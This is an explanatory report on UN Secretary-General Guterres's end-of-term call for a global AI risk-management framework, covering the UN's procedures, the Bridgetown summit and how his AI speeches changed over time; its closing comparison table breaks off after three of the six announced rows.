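# Guterres's end-of-term push for global AI governance and its prospects under the next UN Secretary-General

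## What a UN Secretary-General can do about AI

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the world's governments to develop within a year a common framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He leaves office on 31 December 2026, after ten years in the post.

Guterres made his request, reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), to the UN's 193 member states because only they can turn it into an agreement. A Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and speaks for the organisation in public, but has no vote in its meetings and no authority over any government or company. The Secretary-General's influence comes mostly from choosing what to propose and whom to bring together to discuss it.

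### The powers of the office

Five articles of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, define the job. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the UN's "chief administrative officer". The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, whose 15 members deal with war and peace. Five of them (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent members with a veto. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). By 4 December the Council had not agreed on a successor to Guterres, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

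This selection process matters for AI because most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are based in the United States or China, and either government can block a candidate. Once in office, the Secretary-General must not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence the Secretary-General (Article 100). The UN describes a "creative tension" in the role, since a Secretary-General who ignored member states' concerns would fail, but the job also includes sometimes disagreeing with them in public.

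The Charter also puts the Secretary-General in charge of hiring and managing staff, under rules set by the General Assembly. Guterres used that power to appoint a technology envoy with a small office before governments agreed to anything more permanent. Article 98 allows the Assembly and the UN's councils to give the Secretary-General further tasks, called mandates, which stay with the office when the person changes. For example, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the UN's scientific panel on AI, governments asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call for experts and recommend 40 of them, but kept the power to appoint them.

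Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter which "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. It is the only political power the Charter gives the Secretary-General directly. A Secretary-General who believed that an AI system, or a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, endangered peace could invoke it without anyone's permission. But the Council would then decide whether to act, and any permanent member could block action with a veto.

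Much of what Secretaries-General do is not in these articles. "Good offices", the UN's term for quiet or public diplomacy to head off a dispute, developed through practice. *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (The Global Observatory, 2026) argues that the next Secretary-General can act before a divided Council does, citing Guterres's appointment of a personal envoy for the Middle East conflict in March 2026. On AI, Guterres has done the equivalent by convening experts and making proposals. According to the timeline in UN ODET's *Who we are*, he called for a global agreement on digital technology in a 2021 report and assembled a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its experts recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments later took up both ideas.

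The Secretary-General can only try to persuade companies. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in July 2026 Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which no company would offer a system accessible to children without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. The UN cannot punish a company that ignores the pledge. Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados and Guterres's co-host in Bridgetown, warned that the AI industry's concentrated power will go unchecked unless governments are prepared to pass laws and set rules for it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

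### How a proposal becomes a UN agreement

A proposal has no formal standing at the UN until someone submits it, and the Secretary-General cannot. Only a member state or the President of the General Assembly, whom the Assembly elects each year, can submit a draft resolution, according to *Action Phase*, part of the UN's guide for student simulations of the organisation. The government that submits a draft is its sponsor and controls the text, and others can join as co-sponsors. The Secretariat (the UN's staff) may help with the drafting if a government asks, and some sponsors base their drafts on recommendations in a Secretary-General's report. Guterres's request would need a government to take it up in this way.

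The Assembly often begins work on a large agreement with a resolution that sets out who will lead the talks and what they should produce. It can ask its President to appoint co-facilitators, usually two ambassadors, who consult the other governments and issue a first version known as the zero draft. Delegations go through this text in meetings called readings, the co-facilitators revise it, and the cycle repeats. If every government can accept the result, the President submits it to the Assembly. If not, the Assembly adopts a procedural decision instead, sometimes only to hold more consultations at a later session, so a deadline can pass without any government having voted against the proposal.

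The Pact for the Future, a broad 2024 agreement that includes the UN's main text on digital technology, followed this route. *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the Assembly's budget advisers, describes the process. At the Assembly's request, its President appointed co-facilitators, who held consultations on an initial draft and its revisions. The Secretariat contributed 11 policy briefs that developed Guterres's earlier ideas. The President submitted the final draft on 20 September 2024. The next day, the Secretariat told governments which paragraphs would cost money, and the Assembly adopted the text on 22 September.

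The cost estimate matters because, under the Assembly's rules, its budget committee must have a chance to report on the expense before members vote on any resolution that involves spending. Even modest resolutions take a lot of bargaining. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the first draft and four revised versions for the 2025 resolution on the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, neither of which can make rules.

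The General Assembly adopts resolutions by consensus or by vote. Consensus requires only that no government asks for a vote, not unanimity, so a delegation may let a text through and then explain its reservations. About 80% of Assembly resolutions pass this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. A single formal objection breaks consensus, and delegations use that threat to win concessions. This leverage is limited because no state has a veto in the Assembly, and the others can call a vote and win it. A vote requires a simple majority of those voting for or against, or two thirds on questions such as the budget or peace and security.

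A determined majority in the General Assembly could outvote the governments that dislike a framework for AI, but the resulting resolution would be a recommendation. Assembly decisions bind states only in a few areas, including the UN's regular budget, elections to its councils and the admission of members, according to Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*. On other matters, a resolution works to the extent that governments choose to follow it, and those that did not vote for it are less likely to. Because frontier developers are concentrated in so few countries, a vote might produce a framework on time but without the support of the governments whose cooperation it most needs.

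### Treaty, declaration or voluntary framework

A treaty is a written agreement that its parties intend to be legally binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* distinguishes two stages in making one. The first is adoption, which fixes the wording. Each state then decides whether to accept the obligations, usually through ratification, which in many countries requires the approval of parliament. A government can therefore vote for a treaty at the UN and never become a party to it. The UN does make treaties about technology, such as the convention on cybercrime that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

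A political declaration sets out principles that governments endorse without taking on legal duties. States generally do not sign or ratify such a text, as the Department of Justice Canada notes, and its force is political or moral. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is the usual example. Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China, for example, is a treaty.

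A voluntary framework is even looser. It is a set of practices, such as common safety tests or a format for reporting accidents, that governments or companies can choose to adopt. Companies can join directly, which they cannot do with an ordinary treaty between states. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to figures French President Emmanuel Macron gave at the Bridgetown summit, published by allAfrica. Macron wanted access to markets to depend on agreeing to its principles. The pledge would then carry a penalty, but only because governments that control access to markets would enforce it.

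The word "framework" alone does not make clear which of these Guterres's request would produce. Diplomats also use it for treaties that set general aims and leave the details to later agreements. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was followed by the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which added specific obligations.

### What the UN already has

The UN's present AI bodies derive from the Global Digital Compact, its basic agreement on digital technology. Guterres proposed a compact, and member states negotiated it and annexed it to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). The compact is a political commitment, so a government or company does not break international law merely by disregarding it. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* limits its aims to "the non-military domain", so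 Guterres's long campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons has to go through other channels.

In the Compact, governments decided to create two AI bodies, and in August 2025 they set the terms for both in a single resolution. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and may not be UN employees, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the Panel, and Guterres introduced them to the press in July 2026 as heading "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The UN General Assembly requires the Panel's yearly report to be "policy-relevant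 but non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments what to do. The Panel's members assess existing research, and the resolution does not entitle them to inspect a company's models or demand its data.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to all governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres has said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, which is probably the best argument for holding the Dialogue at the UN. Its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary, and participants do not negotiate rules.

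One provision of the resolution comes closer to a negotiation. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in 2027, are to consult governments in order "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The outcome is to feed into a later review of the Compact. Governments would have to make further decisions to turn such understandings into common tests or independent oversight.

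The Secretary-General also has the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which replaced the technology envoy's office on 1 January 2025. Member states had asked for a proposal in the Compact, and the Assembly approved the office after Guterres supplied one. But the Assembly's budget committee followed budget advisers' recommendation to reject all ten new posts in the plan, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. UN ODET lists its mandate as advising UN leaders on technology, promoting digital cooperation, arranging policy discussions, coordinating the work of other UN agencies and supporting the Compact. The listed tasks do not include regulating or testing AI systems.

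Governments have places to discuss Guterres's Bridgetown request, but no existing body has a mandate to write the framework. Whether a body gets that mandate depends first on what he asked for, and reports differ. The UN news service's account, carried by allAfrica, described a call to "begin discussions", while Xinhua reported a request to develop the framework within a year. The outcome also depends on which governments support the idea, who will promote it after he leaves office, and whether 193 governments can agree within a year.

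## What the Bridgetown texts ask governments to do

Guterres spoke at least three times in Bridgetown on 23 November. He opened the summit, held an on-stage conversation with Mottley and talked to reporters at the close. The request for a framework comes from his own remarks. The summit's outcome document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is a separate text, which Xinhua describes as an appeal for investment in poorer countries.

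### Whether the request has a deadline

According to the UN News report on allAfrica, Guterres told reporters that the Bridgetown call asked governments to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risks. The news agency AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), quoted him making a stronger request, that member states "develop within the next year" a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework backed by independent and credible oversight. The Belgian agency Belga paraphrased the deadline as "by next year" in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

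Both sentences are probably genuine, and Guterres probably said both to reporters at the close. Xinhua published the one-year request alongside his closing remarks to the press. An AFP reporter questioned him, and the elements AFP gives as a starting point match the list he read to reporters. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, reports that his opening speech called for a framework with independent oversight, but mentions no deadline. However, AFP describes him as addressing the conference, so he may have used the stronger sentence on stage instead.

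The two sentences are compatible: governments would start talking now and finish within a year. But they set very different standards for success.

If governments need only "begin discussions", they could do so almost at once. A delegation could submit a draft resolution to open talks, or the co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue could add the framework to their consultations. Arguably the summit was enough, since UN News had said three days earlier that the meeting would open discussion on the proposal, in a report carried by Global Issues as *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This version of the request sets no deadline for finishing the discussions.

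Governments need to finish a text to "develop" a framework. The deadline is 23 November 2027 on the most natural reading, or the end of that year on a generous reading of Belga's paraphrase. A pact among a few rich countries would hardly be "globally inclusive", but a text that all 193 member states helped to write could qualify even if some then declined to accept it. A "principles-based" framework is easier to develop because governments could agree on general aims and leave thresholds and procedures to each country.

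Oversight is the hard part because a working overseer needs staff, money and access to models, which governments would struggle to arrange in the same twelve months. A lenient reader might accept a paragraph promising oversight, but a fair test would be whether governments have adopted a text, open to every member state, that names who does the overseeing. Guterres will have been out of office for almost eleven months by then. He told reporters he would advise his successor that proper control of AI is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

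### What each element would require

The list on allAfrica has six items: shared safety measures, a common testing method, safeguards and standards, minimum transparency, independent checks on advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise manage the rest. Xinhua adds openness about serious incidents and near misses. None of these items is defined, so the burden on companies could be light or heavy depending on how governments fill in the details.

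Shared safety measures would presumably be a minimum set of precautions for developers, such as guarding a model against theft, watching for misuse after release and having a plan to withdraw it. A government would have to decide whether to write them into law, require them only of companies that sell to the state, or just recommend them. A company would face one set of precautions instead of a different one in each country, and would have less reason to fear that a competitor was gaining time by skipping them. Guterres raised that worry in September when he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", quoted in AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

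"Clear safeguards and standards" overlaps with the shared measures. A standard is a written specification precise enough to check a product against. One way to tell the two items apart is to read the shared measures as naming the precautions and the standards as setting how good they have to be. On that reading, the standards would be the expensive part for a company, because it would have to document its work and show that it meets them. Governments would need people who can tell whether it does.

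Guterres went further than anything on the list when asked what people should take away from the summit. He said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require companies to hold back any model that nobody yet knew how to test properly. But he also told reporters that the aim was not to stop innovation, and none of the six items would create a power to delay a release.

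Guterres explained testing more fully than the other elements. In his opening speech he asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology, according to EconoTimes, while accepting that national approaches would differ. Test results depend heavily on method. Two institutes can reach different verdicts on the same model if they ask different questions, try harder or less hard to get around its safeguards, or set different thresholds for "dangerous". With an agreed method, a country that has no laboratory could rely on another country's results. Its government would have to accept a foreign institute's judgement, and the company that developed the model would have to give testers access to it, preferably before release and in the version it sells.

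Guterres also wanted every country to be able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. He drew on a capacity-building brief that the Scientific Panel had published on 22 November, the day before the summit. According to allAfrica, the brief highlights the value of countries testing systems in their own languages to show where "they fall short or are unsafe". Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language, and testing only in English would miss this.

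Tailoring tests to local languages makes the results somewhat harder to compare across countries. A Norwegian regulator cannot compare its own scores with those from questions written for speakers of one Caribbean creole. Governments could agree on the procedure (what to test for, how hard to try, how to report the result) and leave each country to write the questions. Each country would then have to develop its own ability to write them, and EconoTimes reports that Guterres saw signs in the brief that countries were doing so.

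"Basic transparency requirements" would probably mean that a company discloses what it tested, what it found and what the model cannot safely do. It could publish this information or give it to a regulator in confidence. Companies would much prefer confidential disclosure where the details might help an attacker or a competitor. "Requirements" also implies that someone can enforce them, which in a voluntary framework would have to be a national government acting under its own law or a customer that refuses to buy without the information.

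Guterres wanted more openness about incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other's failures. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, so often only the company knows it happened. Reporting it embarrasses the company and may lead to a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to others. Governments that want such reports usually have to offer something in return, such as confidentiality or protection from penalties. They would also need a common definition of "serious", because otherwise one country would report a failure as an incident while another treated it as a routine bug.

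A warning is useful only to a country that can act on it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries, according to Global Issues.

Independent evaluation and oversight would be the most demanding request for everyone. Evaluation means someone other than the developer tests the model. Oversight also includes following up, for instance by checking that the company fixed the problems testers found. Every version of the request includes the word "independent", but none specifies of whom. A state-run institute may be independent of the company it examines and still answer to a government that wants its own companies to win. If the United States and China accepted oversight that was also independent of governments, they would be letting outsiders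 judge their most valuable technology.

Support for poorer countries requires little of AI companies unless they are donors. Guterres pointed to a UN-supported network with 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and he has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building. Without that help, the other six elements would work mainly for countries that can already test models, and the rest would have to accept test results they couldn't check.

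### Mottley's demands

Mottley wanted two things that are not on Guterres's list. She agreed that a frontier AI lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. She wanted the terms of sale to give the buyer the right to say "that's it. No more".

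As she put it, the kill switch is a contract term, and a government could ask for it tomorrow in its own purchases. Requiring it for every bank and business in the country would take a law. Switching off a model also switches off whatever depends on it, so a ministry that relies on one would need a fallback before it risked using the kill switch. No seller can switch off a model published for anyone to download, because the copies run on users' own machines.

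The kill switch would probably not have saved the bank in the example. The agent that broke in might be running on servers abroad for a customer with no connection to Barbados, and ending the island's own access would not stop it. Liability fits that case better, since it gives the lab a reason to prevent the attack. But Barbados would have to establish whose agent it was, show that the lab was at fault and not just the customer who gave the instructions, and then collect from a company with few assets on the island. An international agreement on who is responsible for an agent's actions would help with all of this, but it would be much closer to a treaty than anything Guterres described.

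Small countries have little bargaining power over such terms, and Mottley complained that they often have no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. Macron's idea of tying market access to safety principles suits a large market better than a small one, unless many small ones act together. Mottley based both of her demands on a broader argument that safety and inclusion are inseparable. She said a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to 谭's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026).

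### Who came and what the summit issued

More than 250 representatives of government bodies, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, 谭 reported, while the UN had expected about 150. People could join online, which may explain some of the difference. Global Issues listed ministers from Norway and Finland among those expected, along with industry leaders, members of the Scientific Panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

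A count of participants is weak evidence of support. Many of the 250 did not represent a government, and a diplomat can attend a meeting just to listen or to prevent outcomes their government doesn't want. The UN had announced in advance that the meeting would produce calls to action and pledges, not a negotiated outcome. Delegations therefore did not bargain over the wording of the Bridgetown Call to Action as they would over a General Assembly resolution, and no government had to decide whether to accept a one-year deadline. By Gill's count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017. Their speeches are good evidence that governments are worried, but a leader can be worried about AI and still oppose independent oversight of it.

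In the Call to Action, the summit urged governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Xinhua attributes the framework and the deadline to Guterres alone and includes neither in its summary of the document. Mottley reported that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This was presumably the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, since Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said afterwards that the summit had heeded it. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Ranne's ministry said the meeting's main message was the need for human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, which almost any government could agree to.

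The most concrete proposal from participants was that governments, businesses and philanthropies should set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, so that every country has at least some computing power to draw on. A small country would struggle to justify a large cluster of its own, much of which would stand idle. A pool spreads the cost and could also support the safety agenda, because testing a model thoroughly takes a good deal of computing. The participating countries would have to agree on where to put the machines, who goes first when demand is high and who replaces the chips when they are out of date.

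Companies have a commercial reason to like this part of the agenda. Microsoft, for example, would like more customers in the Global South. Smith said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

### What the request leaves open

Gill gave the clearest statement of the framework's legal form before the summit: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described it as something countries could use to build up their own national safety infrastructure. That removes most of what a cautious government might object to, and it makes a one-year timetable more believable because the text needs no ratification. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the request. If each country can use the framework as it likes, the "requirements" bind nobody until a parliament acts, and the independent oversight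 may consist of whatever national bodies governments choose to set up.

Guterres did not name a forum for the negotiations. He insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. In the same conversation, he said that the UN and other bodies from the postwar years are "not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies and people. Member states could negotiate in the General Assembly, the Global Dialogue or a new process, and a government that wanted to slow things down could spend months arguing about which forum to use.

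The request also does not specify who would carry out the oversight. National safety institutes already have testers, but few countries have such an institute. An international body would be more credible to countries without an institute, but it would be much harder to persuade the governments where the developers are based to accept it. As a compromise, several national institutes could test the same model and publish their results together. That would fit Gill's description and give some protection against one government's bias.

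The request does not define the "advanced" models that need independent evaluation or specify what should trigger stronger safeguards. Governments could use the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure and a rough guide to danger. They could use results on tests of dangerous abilities, which measure the danger more directly but depend on the common testing that the framework is supposed to create. Or they could use the number of people who rely on a system, which would cover popular products but miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

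Military systems are probably outside the framework, since the summit's discussions excluded them. Guterres repeated his support there for a ban on autonomous weapons, calling it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill. But armies can also use general-purpose models, and the request does not specify whether a model sold to both hospitals and armed forces would need the same tests for both.

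The Bridgetown texts appeal for money to a wide range of possible funders, from governments to foundations, but there is no published sum or schedule of contributions. Testing in local languages, incident teams and regional computing would need funding every year, including after the deadline.

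## How Guterres's position on AI changed in his speeches

In 2026, Guterres said more about AI in his speeches than before and asked for more specific safety measures. This partly supports AFP's report from Bridgetown, carried by The Express Tribune, which describes him as "increasingly vocal" about AI safety and the threat of "killer robots" as the end of his term approaches. But he has held the same position on killer robots since 2018, and in 2023 he was open to a more powerful UN body than anything he proposed in Bridgetown.

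### The record before 2026

Guterres raised AI in his first address to the opening of the General Assembly, in September 2017. He said it could transform lives, but might also have a dramatic effect on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". In his Geneva speech of July 2026, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he recalled that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in 2017. Johnson lists the 2017 address as an early call for AI controls, but in the lines Guterres quotes from it, he warned about AI without asking governments to do anything.

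His first concrete demand, which he began making in 2018, was for international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. He described them as politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. He repeated both phrases in May 2025, when he "once again" called for a ban, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), and in Geneva in 2026. At the 2021 General Assembly he spoke about AI in weapons and predicted that any future major confrontation would start with a massive cyberattack, The Washington Times (2021) reported. He asked where the legal frameworks were to deal with that.

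After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Guterres began to speak about AI more broadly. In June 2023 he told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but that only member states could create one. On 18 July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he warned that terrorists, criminals and governments could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale, and he welcomed calls for a new UN body. He mentioned three possible models: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only assesses research. These organizations have different powers, so he had not settled on how much power the new body should have.

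Guterres was firmer about weapons. Two days after the Council meeting he published a policy brief, A New Agenda for Peace, which urged states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, welcomed the deadline as "a crucial recognition" of the dangers. That October, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for specific prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on others in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*.

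Also in October 2023, Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, he explained that he wanted them to examine how to share AI's benefits while addressing its risks. He was already worried that a few countries and companies held most of the power. The experts published an interim report that December and a final one in September 2024. Besides the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, they proposed a network to build AI skills in poorer countries and a global fund to help pay for them. They decided against recommending an international AI agency for the time being, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

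Since then, Guterres has largely kept to the experts' list. In his main speeches on AI in Paris, Geneva and Shanghai, he promoted the panel, the dialogue, the network or the fund, and never mentioned an agency. If "increasingly vocal" means asking for stronger institutions, he became less vocal after 2023.

Guterres's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was mostly about inequality. AI's power "sits in the hands of a few", he said in *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, and he wanted to prevent a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". He urged everyone to support the creation of the Scientific Panel "without delay", and said that committing to global guardrails was in the interest of governments and technology leaders. He set no deadline, and did not discuss testing frontier models or losing control of them.

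By September 2025 he sounded more urgent, telling the Security Council that "the window is closing to shape AI", according to UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025). In the same debate he said that humanity's fate could not be left to an algorithm, and repeated his 2026 deadline for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, the United Nations reported. He still had 15 months in office, so he was using last-chance language well before the end of his term.

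### July 2026: Geneva and Shanghai

Guterres had raised some of his Geneva themes at a summit in New Delhi in February. He said in *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026) that AI's future should not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". The next day he argued that without "a common baseline" different regions would adopt incompatible technical standards, which would raise costs and weaken safety, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026).

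On 6 July, Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He said an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He drew three warnings from the Scientific Panel's first report. The first was that AI was spreading too fast for institutions to adapt, having reached a billion people in two years, compared with 15 for the internet. The second was that a handful of companies and countries held most of the computing power, data and talent. The third was that AI-generated lies could now persuade people as effectively as the truth, while genuine evidence could be dismissed as fake.

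Guterres also borrowed programmers' slang, saying that vibe-coding could do wonders but "we cannot vibe-code the future of humanity". To vibe-code is to let an AI system write software and accept the result if it seems to work, without examining it closely. He was objecting to trusting a system because nothing has gone wrong yet, and much of what he asked for that day was some form of checking.

He set four priorities:

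- **Safety.** He wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. This is the closest precursor of the Bridgetown request.
- **Red lines.** In justice, health care and policing, machines could inform decisions, but humans had to make them and answer for them.
- **Capacity.** Private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year. Guterres called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison, and asked governments to support the new network and fund.
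- **Transparency.** He meant the environmental kind. Major AI companies should disclose the carbon, water and land their systems use, and commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. By November he was using the word mainly for information about safety.

The AI Child Safety Pledge, part of the safety priority, was Guterres's most detailed request to companies. It has three rules for any system a child can access. A company should not deploy the system without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. It should not allow its AI to generate sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove such images. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to human support. Guterres pointed out that governments test medicines and toys before children get them.

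The first rule could cover almost every general-purpose chatbot, since children can access most of them. The second is the easiest to judge, because an image either breaks it or does not. The third depends on a system recognising distress in a typed conversation and on a human service taking over, and many countries lack such a service. Guterres gave companies no date for signing.

In Geneva, with less than six months of 2026 left, Guterres again called for a legal ban on killer robots but didn't repeat his deadline.

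Eleven days later he addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with a different emphasis. *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026) put capacity first, safety second and sustainability third. The main danger he described was that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He praised China's diplomacy on AI and called its open-source strategy "an enormous global success". He spoke only briefly about safety, but asked for "common approaches to testing", a phrase he used again in Bridgetown. He said that humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions, but did not name killer robots or mention frontier systems.

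A Secretary-General needs China's cooperation and will usually flatter a host. Still, the difference between two speeches given eleven days apart is a reason to treat the whole chronology with caution, because a change of emphasis may reflect the audience.

### September 2026: pauses, pacing and a new phrase

Guterres went further when he met reporters on 16 September, before the General Assembly's annual week of leaders' speeches. According to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), he spent nearly half his remarks on AI and listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

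Guterres said a growing number of the people building AI were warning that development was outpacing understanding, and that some wanted a pause. According to The Express Tribune, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for a slowdown that month, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead.

Guterres did not endorse a pause himself. He said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A company that pauses loses ground to competitors that don't pause or only claim to, so every company has a reason to keep going. He said that anyone who thought development should slow once the dangers grew too large would need "more than good intentions". He wanted governments to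 agree on when increasingly powerful systems might need stronger safeguards, but Xinhua does not report a named framework or a deadline.

Six days later, opening the Assembly's general debate on 22 September, Guterres called for work towards a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework" backed by independent oversight, according to Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) has the same phrase, and this is his earliest reported use of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already used the name in January 2023 for a voluntary framework that companies use to organise their own checks. Guterres added the multilateral element and the independent oversight.

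He also asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development, which he had not done in Geneva or Shanghai. His model was the channels that nuclear rivals set up during the Cold War to avoid misunderstandings and keep crises from escalating. He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to share information about emerging safety risks and cooperate on testing. The Cold War comparison fits hotlines and notifications better than it fits the framework, because two hostile governments can run a hotline without an outside body overseeing them.

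The address was Guterres's last to the Assembly as Secretary-General. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, put AI regulation ahead of wars and climate change when summarising Guterres's appeals. Guterres warned that humans were handing power to machines while governments were losing it to corporations and individuals (Louis, 2026, *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*). Donald Trump, speaking from the same podium that day, rejected international control of AI.

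### November 2026: the one-year limit

Guterres's earliest reported use of the one-year limit was in Bridgetown on 23 November. Neither Moyo nor Xinhua mentions a deadline in September, and the UN's preview of the summit, carried by Global Issues, did not mention a date either. The limit seems to have been added late, or at least his staff did not advertise it.

The danger he stressed also shifted a little. In September he said that "the danger is technology without accountability". He repeated that in Bridgetown, but added "power without responsibility" and called AI the cause of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica. He had worried about concentrated power since at least 2023, but by November he was saying that states were losing power, an argument that might appeal more to governments that have never thought much about AI safety.

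He addressed the Security Council the next day, in a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. He warned about AI on the battlefield, falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, and an uncontrolled race driven by commerce and geopolitical rivalry. Linking AI to the systems that command nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe", he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked governments to urgently start talks on a binding autonomous weapons agreement and to work toward the risk management framework. Xinhua's report does not mention the one-year limit. Guterres probably left it out himself, since a reporter would be unlikely to omit the most newsworthy part of the proposal a day after it had made headlines. He may have thought the deadline was a matter for all member states and did not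 belong in a debate about peace and security.

These are the six statements side by side:

| Statement (2026) | Main danger | Main request | Addressee | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 6 July | Speed, concentrated power, falsehoods | Common baselines and testing, child safety, funds for poorer countries | Governments and AI companies | 2030 for renewable power; none for safety | Guterres |
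| Shanghai, 17 July | Wider inequality between countries | AI capacity for developing countries, common testing | Governments, especially China, and AI companies | 2030 for renewable power; none for safety | Guterres |
| Press conference, 16 September | Development outrunning understanding of the risks | Coordinated guardrails in place of isolated pauses | Governments | None reported | Xinhua |
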